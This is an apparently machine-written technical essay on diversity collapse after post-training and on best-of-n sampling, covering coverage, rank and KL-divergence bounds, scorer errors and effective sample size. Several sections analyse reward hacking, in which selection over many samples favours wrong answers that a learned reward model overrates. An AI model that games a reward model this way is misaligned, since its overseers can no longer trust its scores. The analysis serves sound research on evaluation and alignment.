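# Diversity collapse in post-trained language models and the effective sample size of best-of-n

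## Drawing many answers from a model that repeats itself

A large language model can give different answers to the same prompt. In best-of-n sampling, a user draws n answers to one prompt, a scorer ranks them, and the user keeps the highest-ranked one. The scorer may be a test suite for code, a proof checker, or a second model trained to predict which answers people like. The method works with any model and needs no further training, but it helps only if the answers differ, and chat models tend to repeat much the same answer. Researchers call this diversity collapse, or mode collapse, and associate it with post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

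### What a draw is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated logits to get a probability. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Softmax converts logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 into probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

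To produce a whole answer, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, has the model compute fresh probabilities, and repeats until a special end token comes up. That is one random draw. Since every step has a probability, the finished text has one too, and multiplication gives it. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then follows with probability 0.77, the pair "all the" has probability 0.34. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, write the general rule for a prompt x and an output y as a product over all positions t:

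p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For a fixed prompt, the model assigns a fixed probability to every possible output. Separate draws are independent, so earlier outputs do not influence later ones. If most of a thousand draws come out alike, it is because a few similar outputs have most of the probability.

Temperature is the usual dial for changing the wheel. The program divides every logit u by a number τ before applying softmax:

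pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

This amounts to raising each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that the total is one again. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, lower values favour whatever was already likely, and higher values flatten the distribution. For their four words Jurafsky and Martin give these figures:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
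| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Temperature acts on each token separately. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, points out that one therefore cannot compute the probability of a multi-token answer at a new temperature by rescaling its old overall probability, because each position has its own total to divide by. Temperature also does not distinguish unusual but sensible words from nonsensical ones. At any given point, many tokens in a real vocabulary make no sense, and a high temperature raises the probability of all of them.

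### Post-training

Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The resulting model, called a base model, continues text, which is often not what a user wants. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reproduce in an earlier draft of their textbook, an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old.

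Post-training is everything that comes afterwards, and it commonly has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue next-token training on prompts paired with good responses. In preference optimisation, they use pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict the judgments and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, fine-tunes directly on the chosen and rejected responses. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where responses are rewarded according to a fixed rule, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the key. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model family trained in this order. Its developers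 also released the intermediate versions, so outsiders can compare how varied a model's responses are before and after each stage.

### Best-of-n, coverage and the tail

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes best-of-n sampling as generating several completions, scoring them, and returning the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged and uses extra compute only at inference. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques. If four completions of one prompt score 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, best-of-4 returns the second. If the four were instead rewordings of one another, all scoring close to 0.5, the user would gain almost nothing over generating one.

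Coverage is the chance that at least one of n draws falls in some target set, such as the correct solutions to a problem. Benchmarks report it as pass@n or pass@k. If a single draw hits the target with probability p, then n independent draws all miss with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so

coverage = 1 − (1−p)ⁿ

If each independent draw has probability p of producing a given solution, the chance that it appears at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A solution with a 1% chance per draw has a 63% chance of appearing in 100 draws and is almost certain to appear in 1,000. When p is small, a 95% chance takes about 3/p draws. The formula applies to one prompt at a time, not to a success rate averaged over prompts. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Two draws per problem solve half of them, but putting the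 average success rate of one half into the formula gives three quarters.

The formula holds however repetitive the model is, because repetition affects the result through p. A model that keeps producing one approach has a high p for targets that approach reaches and a low p for most others, so whether the repetition hurts depends on the target.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether a selector can recognise the right answer among the draws. Bay and Yearick (2026) separate coverage from selection for this reason in *When More Sampling Hurts*. With a perfect selector, delivered accuracy equals coverage, and a proof checker comes close to this. Most tasks have no such checker, and a learned reward model can score a wrong answer above a right one. If the selector finds the right answer in only 88% of the cases where one is present, a figure from *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, accuracy can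 never exceed 88%, however many answers the user draws.

From here on, the tail of a distribution means the outputs that are rare under that distribution and extreme on a stated score. Both the distribution and the score need to be named. For example, a proof by an unusual route may be very rare in a chat model's output but fairly ordinary in mathematicians' writing. The distribution used to judge rarity is called the reference distribution, and it may be that of the base model, the post-trained model or human text.

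### How the loss of variety came to notice

The phrase "mode collapse" came into use for language models largely through janus's November 2022 blog post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. Both OpenAI models are now several generations out of date, so the post's value is mostly historical. janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, had noticed that text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies to the question "are bugs real?" even at temperature 1, while the base model's replies varied widely. text-davinci-002 assigned most tokens in its reply a very high probability, frequently above 99%.

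The best-known example in the post is a request for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the request often changed the favourite, usually to 33 or 42, and the top choice took from about 10% to 70% of the probability. janus tried to rule out the possibility that the model was imitating people, who are also poor at generating random numbers, by attributing the number to a fair die, but the answers were still lopsided. A prompt that imitated a Python session, however, gave a fairly flat distribution.

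Several readers suggested that post-training had merely lowered the effective temperature, but janus had evidence against this. The numbers the tuned model chose most often seemed unrelated to those the base model chose most often, apart from 42, and lowering the temperature cannot change their ranking. Raising the temperature did not undo the effect either. At 1.4 the replies about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they became incoherent. When janus edited replies partway through and let the model continue, the text often returned to the same closing sentence. These observations come from a handful of prompts, not a controlled study, but they did suggest that post-training had done more than lower the temperature.

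The post, including its title, originally attributed mode collapse to RLHF. janus later learned from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF, and added a correction at the top. A reply from Conjecture the following March, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned that model on highly rated samples, a form of supervised training. The reply also included tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and the preference for 97 did not recur. Across four prompts, the base model was not consistently more random than the tuned ones. A possible reason, according to the reply, is that RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model, while ordinary fine-tuning does not.

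The reply acknowledges that it tested few prompts. It also adds that the GPT-4 technical report, published later, did show an RLHF model with narrower answer probabilities than its base. A commenter raised what I think is a more serious problem, which is that the reply measured randomness one token at a time. The commenter's example came from janus's post, which relays a story from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had once over-trained a model to produce positive sentiment, and its stories ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model might choose each word quite freely and still end every story the same way.

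The exchange showed that a model can lose variety without RLHF, but left the broader cause open. The random-number test still reveals a loss of variety in newer models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100. When 42 was forbidden, the model answered 37 in 52% of calls.

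Ansari avoided sampling noise by computing the probability of each integer directly, for 15 small open models in both base and tuned versions. The tuned version was less uniform in all 15 pairs. When choosing from 1 to 30, the base version of Google's gemma-3-4b gives 17 slightly less than an even share, while the tuned version gives it a probability of 0.9996, so a thousand draws would all be 17 about two-thirds of the time. The tuned models do not all favour the same number, and a base model's preferences do not predict which number its tuned version will favour. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, for example, leaned towards 17 before tuning but put almost all its probability on 15 afterwards.

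Random numbers are a convenient test because the right distribution is known. Ordinary writing has no such standard, but the narrowing appears there too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that, in the Olmo 3 family, 16 answers to a prompt were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers in the base model and about 1.8 after post-training.

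Distinct answers are hard to count. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time, and described the results as two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Many of the river answers differ only in whether the river is "ceaseless" or "relentless". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and disputed that description. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 answers, but the rest contained many other images, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, for 37 in all. They also calculated the effective number of images, which is the number of equally common images that would be just as varied, and found 6.23 over all the answers and 1.86 over those that offered a single metaphor.

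The same text can thus count as 750 answers, 37 images, about six or about two. If 1,000 draws from a model are mostly paraphrases of one answer, the user may have 1,000 possibilities to choose from or only two, depending on how they are counted. The difference determines whether further draws are worth making in a search for a proof or a working program, since rewording a failed approach seldom makes it work. It also matters for arguments that picking the best of a vast number of human-like plans would yield a dangerously extreme one, because those arguments depend on how far into the tail the draws go.

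## How far into the tail the best of n samples reaches

The rule that a 95% chance of hitting a target takes about 3/p draws follows from the coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, 1 − p is close to e^(−p), so the chance of missing every time is close to e^(−np). For 95% coverage, that chance must fall to 0.05, so np must equal the natural logarithm of 20, or about 2.996. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/p draws.

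The number of draws needed therefore depends more on how rare the target is than on how certain we want to be of drawing it. Raising the chance of drawing it at least once from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more draws, while a target ten times rarer takes ten times as many. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that best-of-n needs on the order of 1/p draws even when the scorer never makes a mistake.

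The rule also works in reverse. A researcher who reads 1,000 answers without finding a particular approach can be 95% confident only that the model produces it less than about 0.3% of the time. The approach could still appear thousands of times in a million answers.

### The rank of the best draw

Measuring coverage requires a target chosen in advance. With a scorer, we can instead measure how high the best sample ranks among all the outputs the model could produce. An output's rank u is the probability that a random sample from the model scores no higher, so an output with u = 0.99 is at the 99th percentile of the model's score distribution.

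Suppose that no two outputs have the same score. A single draw is then equally likely to land at any rank, since the top tenth of the distribution comes up a tenth of the time, and so on. The best of n draws has rank u or lower only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The corresponding density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and its average is

∫₀¹ u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n+1)

The best of 9 draws is on average at the 90th percentile, the best of 99 at the 99th, and the best of 9,999 at the 99.99th. We can show this without calculus. If we draw n + 1 outputs and set one aside, all n + 1 are equally likely to be the best, so the one set aside beats the other n with probability 1/(n+1).

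This calculation doesn't depend on what the outputs contain. If a model's answers are nearly all rewordings of one metaphor, and the scorer gives each rewording a slightly different score, the best of 99 draws is still at the 99th percentile on average, just as it would be for a model with a thousand different metaphors. Near-duplicates change only which output is at that rank, which for the first model is probably a well-phrased version of the same metaphor.

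Exact duplicates are different because a fixed scorer gives them identical scores. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) show how ties affect the win rate, the chance that the best of n outscores a single fresh draw, counting a tie as half a win. The win rate is n/(n+1) without ties and lower with them. If the top-scoring output has probability ε, the win rate cannot exceed 1 − ε/2, because the fresh draw is that output with probability ε, and the best of n can then only tie. A model that gives its best available answer 40% of the time therefore has a win rate of at most 80%, however large n is.

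### What a higher rank is worth

How much better the best sample is depends on the shape of the score distribution and can't be determined from rank alone. The usual starting point is to assume that scores are normally distributed. The table gives the average score of the best draw under that assumption, in standard deviations above the model's mean.

| Draws | Average percentile of the best | Average score of the best |
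|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 99.01 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 99.90 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 99.99 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999 | 4.86 |

The first 100 draws raise the average maximum by 2.5 standard deviations, and the next 9,900 raise it by about 1.3 more. For large n, the average maximum grows roughly like √(2 ln n). Doubling from 100 draws to 200 adds about 0.24 standard deviations, while doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 adds about 0.17 and requires a hundred times as many additional draws.

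The expected best of n samples lies some number of standard deviations above the mean, so its score also depends on how large the standard deviation is. Suppose two models have normally distributed scores that average 50 points on some test, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. The best of 100 draws scores about 75 for the first and 60 for the second. If the narrower model instead averages 60, it is slightly ahead at 10 draws (66 against 65) but behind at 100 (70 against 75). With normal scores, a model with a higher mean but a smaller standard deviation always falls behind once n is large enough.

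*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) finds a similar dependence on spread by a different argument. Under assumptions the paper calls strong, including roughly normal rewards, best-of-n resembles multiplying each output's probability by e^(r/β) and renormalising. Here r is the reward, β is roughly σ/√(2 ln n), and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This reweighting raises the mean of a normal distribution by σ²/β, or about σ√(2 ln n). For a given n, the gain is therefore proportional to σ, so a model with half the spread gains half as many points.

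The gain from taking the best of n samples depends on how much their scores vary. Samples can differ widely in content but score almost the same, or repeat one idea with very uneven quality. The table assumes normally distributed scores, and real scores may not be normal. Gains stop at the top of the scale if it has a ceiling, such as passing every test. If the scores have a heavier tail than the normal distribution, a large n helps more than the table shows.

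### How far selection moves the distribution

Researchers often describe the strength of best-of-n by how far it moves the output distribution from the original one, and measure the move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution q and an original p, it is

KL(q‖p) = average of ln( q(y)/p(y) ), over outputs y drawn from q

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If selection made every output it returned exactly ten times as likely as before, the divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3. Papers on alignment commonly plot the reward a method gains against its KL divergence, on the view that a model close to its original distribution has kept its original abilities.

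Many of these papers use the formula ln n − (n−1)/n for the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the base distribution. If u is a draw's rank in the base distribution, scaled from 0 to 1, then u has a uniform density for a single draw and density n·uⁿ⁻¹ for the best of n. The log of the ratio of these densities is ln n + (n−1) ln u. The average of ln u over winning draws is −1/n, which gives the formula. The divergence is 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 8.2 nats at n = 10,000, and it grows without limit as n increases.

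The derivation treats ranks as continuous, which assumes that no single output has appreciable probability. Beirami and colleagues proved that without this assumption the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two outputs, 0 and 1, each with probability one half, where the scorer prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Always returning 1 would double that output's probability, so the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.693. The true divergence is 0.685 at n = 10 and barely higher at n = 100, while the formula gives 1.40 and 3.6.

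Beirami and colleagues also bound the size of the error:

formula − true KL ≤ 2n(n−1) · e^(−H₂)

Here H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order 2, defined as −ln Σ p(y)², where the sum runs over all outputs. Since p(y)² is the chance that two independent draws are both y, the sum, which equals e^(−H₂), is the chance that two draws are the same. Its reciprocal is one version of the effective number of outputs. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n draws, so the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs. If two draws match one time in a million, the formula is off by at most 0.02 at n = 100. At n = 1,000 the bound rises to about 2, which is too loose to be much use when the formula gives 5.9.

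Tests on the instruction-tuned model Gemma 9B fit this account. On prompts that leave little room for variety, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula already gave a value well above the true divergence at around 20 draws. The prompts were hand-picked, so the tests illustrate the effect but don't measure how common it is.

"Coincide" means that the texts are identical. A model could give the same argument in a thousand long answers without repeating a text, and the formula would then be close to exact. A KL divergence of 3.6 would correctly measure how much the distribution over texts had moved, but the user would still have seen only one argument. A large divergence is therefore not evidence that selection has reached new ideas.

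Another of their constructed examples shows that a plateau in the best score is weak evidence that a model can't produce anything better. The example has 200 outputs. The best has a probability of one in 100,000, the second-best one in 1,000, and the third-best one in 10. As n increases, the divergence levels off once the third-best output dominates, climbs again around n = 1,000 when the second-best starts to appear, and climbs once more around n = 100,000. Someone who stopped at 100 draws because the results had stopped improving would probably have missed both of the better outputs.

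### At most n times as likely

Best-of-n obeys a limit that is simpler than any of this. An output can win only if it appears among the n draws. Each draw produces it with probability p(y), so the chance that it appears at all is at most n·p(y), and hence

probability that best-of-n returns y ≤ n · p(y)

*BOND* (2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns y as p(y) times a sum of n terms. Each term is a probability, so the sum is at most n. This gives the same limit, n·p(y), and allows for ties. The argument also works for a set of outputs, such as all programs that contain a certain bug, and it holds for every scorer, including one designed to pick bad outputs.

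Best of 1,000 can therefore raise an output's probability from one in a million to at most one in a thousand. Rare outputs at the very top of the ranking come close to this limit because they are selected nearly every time they appear, but common outputs cannot, since n times their probability would exceed one. Arguments about whether selection can produce a catastrophic plan from a mostly harmless distribution depend heavily on this factor of n.

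In the limit, p(y) is the probability of y under the model being sampled, at the prompt and temperature in use. If post-training has made an output 1,000 times rarer, best of 1,000 from the post-trained model can at most restore the frequency it had in single draws from the base model. If post-training has made the output more common, a single draw from the post-trained model may produce it more often than best-of-n from the base model would.

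### When the scorer makes mistakes

The analysis so far assumes the score is accurate, but learned reward models make mistakes. For questions with a definite answer, *Majority of the Bests* (2025) notes that best-of-n succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. One right answer among the samples is therefore enough if the scorer is perfect, but best-of-n does no better than a single draw if the scorer cannot tell right from wrong.

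Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study how the contest between the highest-scoring right and wrong answers changes as n grows. If a single answer is right with probability p, then n draws contain about np right answers and n(1−p) wrong ones. Suppose the scores are normally distributed in each group, with mean μc and standard deviation σc for correct answers, and μw and σw for wrong ones. The top score in each group then grows roughly as its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln n). The means matter most at small n, but the standard deviations matter more as n grows because they multiply the growing term. There are therefore four possible patterns, depending on which group has the higher mean and which has the larger standard deviation.

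| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards zero |

In the second pattern, which researchers call reward hacking, selection finds outputs that the scorer overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the same four patterns and compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. As a user draws more answers, the top-scoring one becomes more likely to be overrated.

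Setting the two top scores equal gives the point where the wrong answers catch up. The condition is μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n), and solving it for n gives

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

Yano and colleagues report average figures for several reward models, so n* can be estimated for a real case. When a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, right answers averaged 4.2 with a standard deviation of about 1.38, and wrong answers averaged 1.1 with a standard deviation of about 2.30. The means differ by 3.1 and the standard deviations by 0.92, so the ratio is 3.36, half its square is 5.6, and n* is about 280.

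A larger Skywork model, built on Llama and scoring answers to the same problems, gave a gap in means of 5.3, with standard deviations of about 4.7 for correct answers and 5.3 for wrong ones. Here n* is so large that no sampling budget would reach it. In both cases the wrong answers have the wider spread, so the top-scoring answer must eventually be wrong as n grows, but a user would notice this only in the first case. The formula for n* has the square of the difference in spreads in the denominator of an exponent, so small errors in estimating that difference change n* enormously.

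The formula is also approximate because, at moderate n, √(2 ln n) overstates how far the maximum of a normal sample lies above the mean. At n = 100, it gives 3.03 standard deviations, while the true average is 2.51. With the exact averages, the two top scores in the first example are equal at about 3,000 answers, half right and half wrong, rather than at 280. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a scale for the crossover, not the exact best number of draws.

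Even when the scores of right answers are more spread out than those of wrong answers, the failure rate falls more slowly with an imperfect scorer than with a perfect one. With a perfect scorer, it falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−np), where p is the chance that a single sample is right. With an imperfect scorer whose scores are normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, it falls only as a power of n, so each further halving multiplies the number of samples needed.

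The experiments used an existing collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored the answers, and best-of-n was simulated by drawing n answers from each pool 1,000 times for every n. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of the tabulated cases. In 71%, the scores of correct answers also had the smaller spread, which puts those cases in the reward-hacking pattern.

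Accuracy over all the problems was still rising at the largest n tested. With the small Skywork scorer, it rose from 32.6% at 32 draws to 37.3% at 8,192. In the cases classed as reward hacking, it rose slightly from 15.8% at 32 draws to 16.3% at 256, then fell to 3.7% at 8,192. Part of that fall is a selection effect, because the group was chosen for containing reward hacking. Most likely, the crossover lies beyond 8,192 draws for many problems, and gains elsewhere outweigh the losses on problems where it comes sooner.

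I would put less weight on the figures at the far end. When a simulation draws 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000, the pool's top-scoring answer turns up more than half the time, so the result for a given problem depends largely on whether one or two particular answers are right. The normal curve also fits the scores imperfectly. On one set of answers to competition mathematics problems, the small Skywork scorer's scores passed a test for normality in 45% of cases for right answers and 23% for wrong ones, while a skewed version of the curve passed in 65% and 43%. This matters for the formula for n*, which assumes normality, but not for the general point about tails.

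Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, obtain a similar trade-off without assuming any shape for the scores. They compare best-of-n with some better policy that one would like to match, and ask how much true reward best-of-n gives up. One ingredient is what they call the coverage coefficient, C. To compute it, draw outputs from the better policy and average the ratio of their probability under that policy to their probability under the model. If the better policy is simply the model restricted to right answers, which have total probability p, then C equals 1/p. The other ingredient is ε², the scorer's average squared error on the model's ordinary outputs. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with true reward on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most about

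C/n + √(n·ε²)

The first term falls as n grows, because the draws are more likely to include a good output. The second term rises because it contains a factor of n. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary outputs but badly wrong on a few rare ones. Best-of-n can make those rare outputs up to n times as common, so the average squared error among the outputs it returns can be up to n times ε².

Suppose C is 10 and the scorer's typical error is 0.01. At n = 100, both terms are 0.1. At n = 10,000, the first term has shrunk to 0.001, but the second has grown to 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, though Huang and colleagues also prove that on some problems the loss does grow with √n. Because of coverage, no method of choosing among the draws can guarantee a loss below a constant times √(C·ε²), whatever the computing budget.

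In their experiments, the accuracy of best-of-n depended heavily on the reward model. With Phi-3-Mini answering GSM8K problems, best of 8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than a single draw under a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, but 13.1% more accurate under a 7-billion-parameter one. They also propose a selection method that limits how strongly high scores are favoured, and prove that its guarantee does not worsen as n grows. With the weaker reward model, this method was 0.9% more accurate than a single draw, although in many of their comparisons its difference from best-of-n was not statistically significant.

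Sriraman and Block (2026) propose a simpler remedy in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, which is to return a random draw from the top 1/M of the draws instead of the single best. With 10,000 draws and M = 100, that means choosing at random among the best 100. However many draws the user makes, no output becomes more than about 100 times as likely as it was in a single draw, so more sampling no longer leads deeper into the region where the scorer fails. Sriraman and Block also show that ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible when the aim is a high win rate rather than a high average reward, which may help explain why it does well in practice.

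### What narrower outputs would change

None of these experiments varies a model's diversity while holding the rest fixed, so the effect of diversity collapse on the contest between right and wrong answers is a matter of inference. The formula for n* suggests that it depends on which answers lose their variety. In the example with n* near 280, the standard deviations were 1.38 for right answers and 2.30 for wrong ones. Keep the means and halve some of the spreads:

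| Spread that halves | Crossover n* |
|---|---|
| Neither | about 280 |
| Right answers only | about 6 |
| Both | about 6 billion |
| Wrong answers only | none, since right answers now have the wider spread |

These figures are as rough as the formula, but the contrast is too large to be explained by the formula's error. If post-training makes a model write its correct solutions in one standard way while its mistakes stay varied, best-of-n should become more likely to select a wrong answer. If the mistakes collapse into one recurring error that the scorer rates low, it should become less likely to do so. If the model settles on a single wrong approach, p is close to zero, and there are hardly any correct answers for even a perfect scorer to select.

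The averages that Yano and colleagues report are weak evidence about which case is more common. They compare the post-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Pythia-12B, an older base model, on the same competition mathematics benchmark. Under four of the six scorers, the post-trained model's scores had lower variance for both right and wrong answers. In all four, the variance was lower by a larger proportion for right answers, which brings the crossover closer. But under the other two scorers, the post-trained model's scores were more spread out. The two models also differ in family, size and ability, any of which could explain the pattern. A proper test would score one model's answers before and after post-training, on the same problems and with the same scorer.

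## What effective sample size can mean

In statistics, the effective sample size of a set of related observations is usually the number of independent observations that would estimate an average equally well. Papers on language models also use this name, or a similar one, for the number of different answers a model gives and for a measure of how well draws from one model can stand in for draws from another. These numbers can differ by a factor of several hundred for the same model and prompt.

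### Estimating an average

The oldest meaning of effective sample size comes from survey sampling. Ten members of one household tell a pollster less about a country than ten strangers do, because people who live together tend to agree. The statistician Leslie Kish set out the correction for this in a 1965 textbook. Bay and Yearick apply it to language models by treating each benchmark problem as a household and the model's repeated answers to it as the members.

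Suppose a model answers each problem n times, and a checker marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let s be the average success rate over all problems, and let ρ be the correlation between the marks of two answers to the same randomly chosen problem. A single mark has variance s(1−s). The sum of n marks has n of these variances plus n(n−1) covariances, each equal to ρ·s(1−s), so the fraction of right answers has variance

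(s(1−s)/n) · (1 + (n−1)ρ)

The second factor is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent marks that would be equally precise:

design-effect sample size = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, the effective sample size is n. Otherwise it cannot exceed 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.1, for example, the effective sample size is 5.3 for ten answers and 9.9 for a thousand, and it cannot exceed 10 however many answers are drawn.

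The correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems. If θ is a problem's own success rate, then ρ is the variance of θ across problems divided by s(1−s). Bay and Yearick estimated ρ from logs that Brown and colleagues released in 2024. The logs contain 10,000 answers to each problem from two benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH.

| Benchmark | Model | Success rate of one draw | Correlation ρ | Ceiling 1/ρ | Coverage at 10,000 draws |
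|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.41 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 0.98 |
| MATH | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.48 | 0.61 | 1.6 | 0.98 |

So 10,000 answers to each problem count as about two. They determine the success rate on that problem to within about one percentage point, but they give no information about how hard the next problem will be. To measure how good a model is at school mathematics, it is better to move on to new problems after two or three answers each. An error bar that treats 256 answers per problem as independent would be about eleven times too narrow. This correction applies only if the benchmark is treated as a sample from a larger population of problems. If the goal is to measure the model's average on exactly these problems, differences in difficulty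 add no error, and all 10,000 answers count.

The effect can be stronger when models act as judges. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked each of seven open-weight models ten times per item whether a response was correct. They computed the correlation between repeated judgments separately for correct and incorrect responses. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of each, it was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A model that misjudges an item once usually misjudges it again, so repeating the question corrects few of its mistakes.

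### Fresh draws are independent even when they look alike

These correlations describe draws pooled over many prompts, so they don't contradict the earlier statement that draws at a fixed prompt are independent.

If half the coins in a bag have two heads and the other half have two tails, two tosses of the same coin always match, so across the whole bag the correlation between the first and second toss is 1. But the first toss doesn't influence the second; it only shows which kind of coin was drawn. The prompt is like the coin because it fixes the probabilities of the answers, and earlier answers don't change them.

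Two draws are independent when the probability of any pair of results is the product of their separate probabilities. If one answer has probability 0.9, two independent draws both give that answer with probability 0.81, so draws can match most of the time and still be independent.

Bay and Yearick checked this with a second log, published by Beeching, Tunstall and Rush of the AI company Hugging Face. In it, the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers each of the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark 256 times per session, at a temperature of 0.8, over five sessions. If some sessions were better than others, a problem's success rate would vary between them by more than chance would explain. The correlation within problems was about 0.0007, compared with 0.40 between problems. Independent draws would give zero, and the small excess may come from technical differences between sessions or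 from the estimator. Even at face value, it reduces the effective sample size of 256 draws only to about 217. The estimate therefore shows almost no dependence, although Bay and Yearick call this a "dependent-draw" log.

Some procedures do make the samples dependent. A user can show the model its earlier answers and ask for another, or pick one prompt at random and reuse it for a whole batch.

### The effective number of outputs

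Repetition at a fixed prompt needs a different measure, the effective number of equally likely outputs. Ecologists use the same idea to count species, and *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) gives the general formula, the Hill number of order q:

D_q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

Here p ranges over the output probabilities, and higher orders give less weight to rare outputs. At order 0, the formula counts every possible output equally. It is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p). At order 2, it gives 1/Σp², the reciprocal of the chance that two draws match.

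The mathematics book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains the order-1 effective number as an average rarity. An output with probability p has rarity 1/p, and the effective number is the geometric mean of these rarities, weighted by probability. The book also shows why to use the exponential of entropy instead of entropy itself. If a plague wipes out 90% of a million equally common species, entropy falls by only 17%, while its exponential falls by 90%.

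Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9, and 1,000 other answers share the remaining 0.1 equally, each with probability one in 10,000. The sum of squares is 0.81001, nearly all of it from the dominant answer, so the effective number of order 2 is 1.2. The entropy is 1.016, and its exponential, the effective number of order 1, is 2.8. The effective number of order 0 is 1,001.

The order-2 number differs from Kish's effective sample size, though the two are easy to confuse. Kish's ρ is a correlation, so it measures how much more often two draws agree than independent draws would. At a fixed prompt the draws are independent, so ρ is zero and all 1,000 draws count in full towards an estimate of how often the model gives its most common answer. Using the 81% chance of a match as ρ by mistake would give a ceiling of 1/0.81, or about 1.2, which is the same as the order-2 number.

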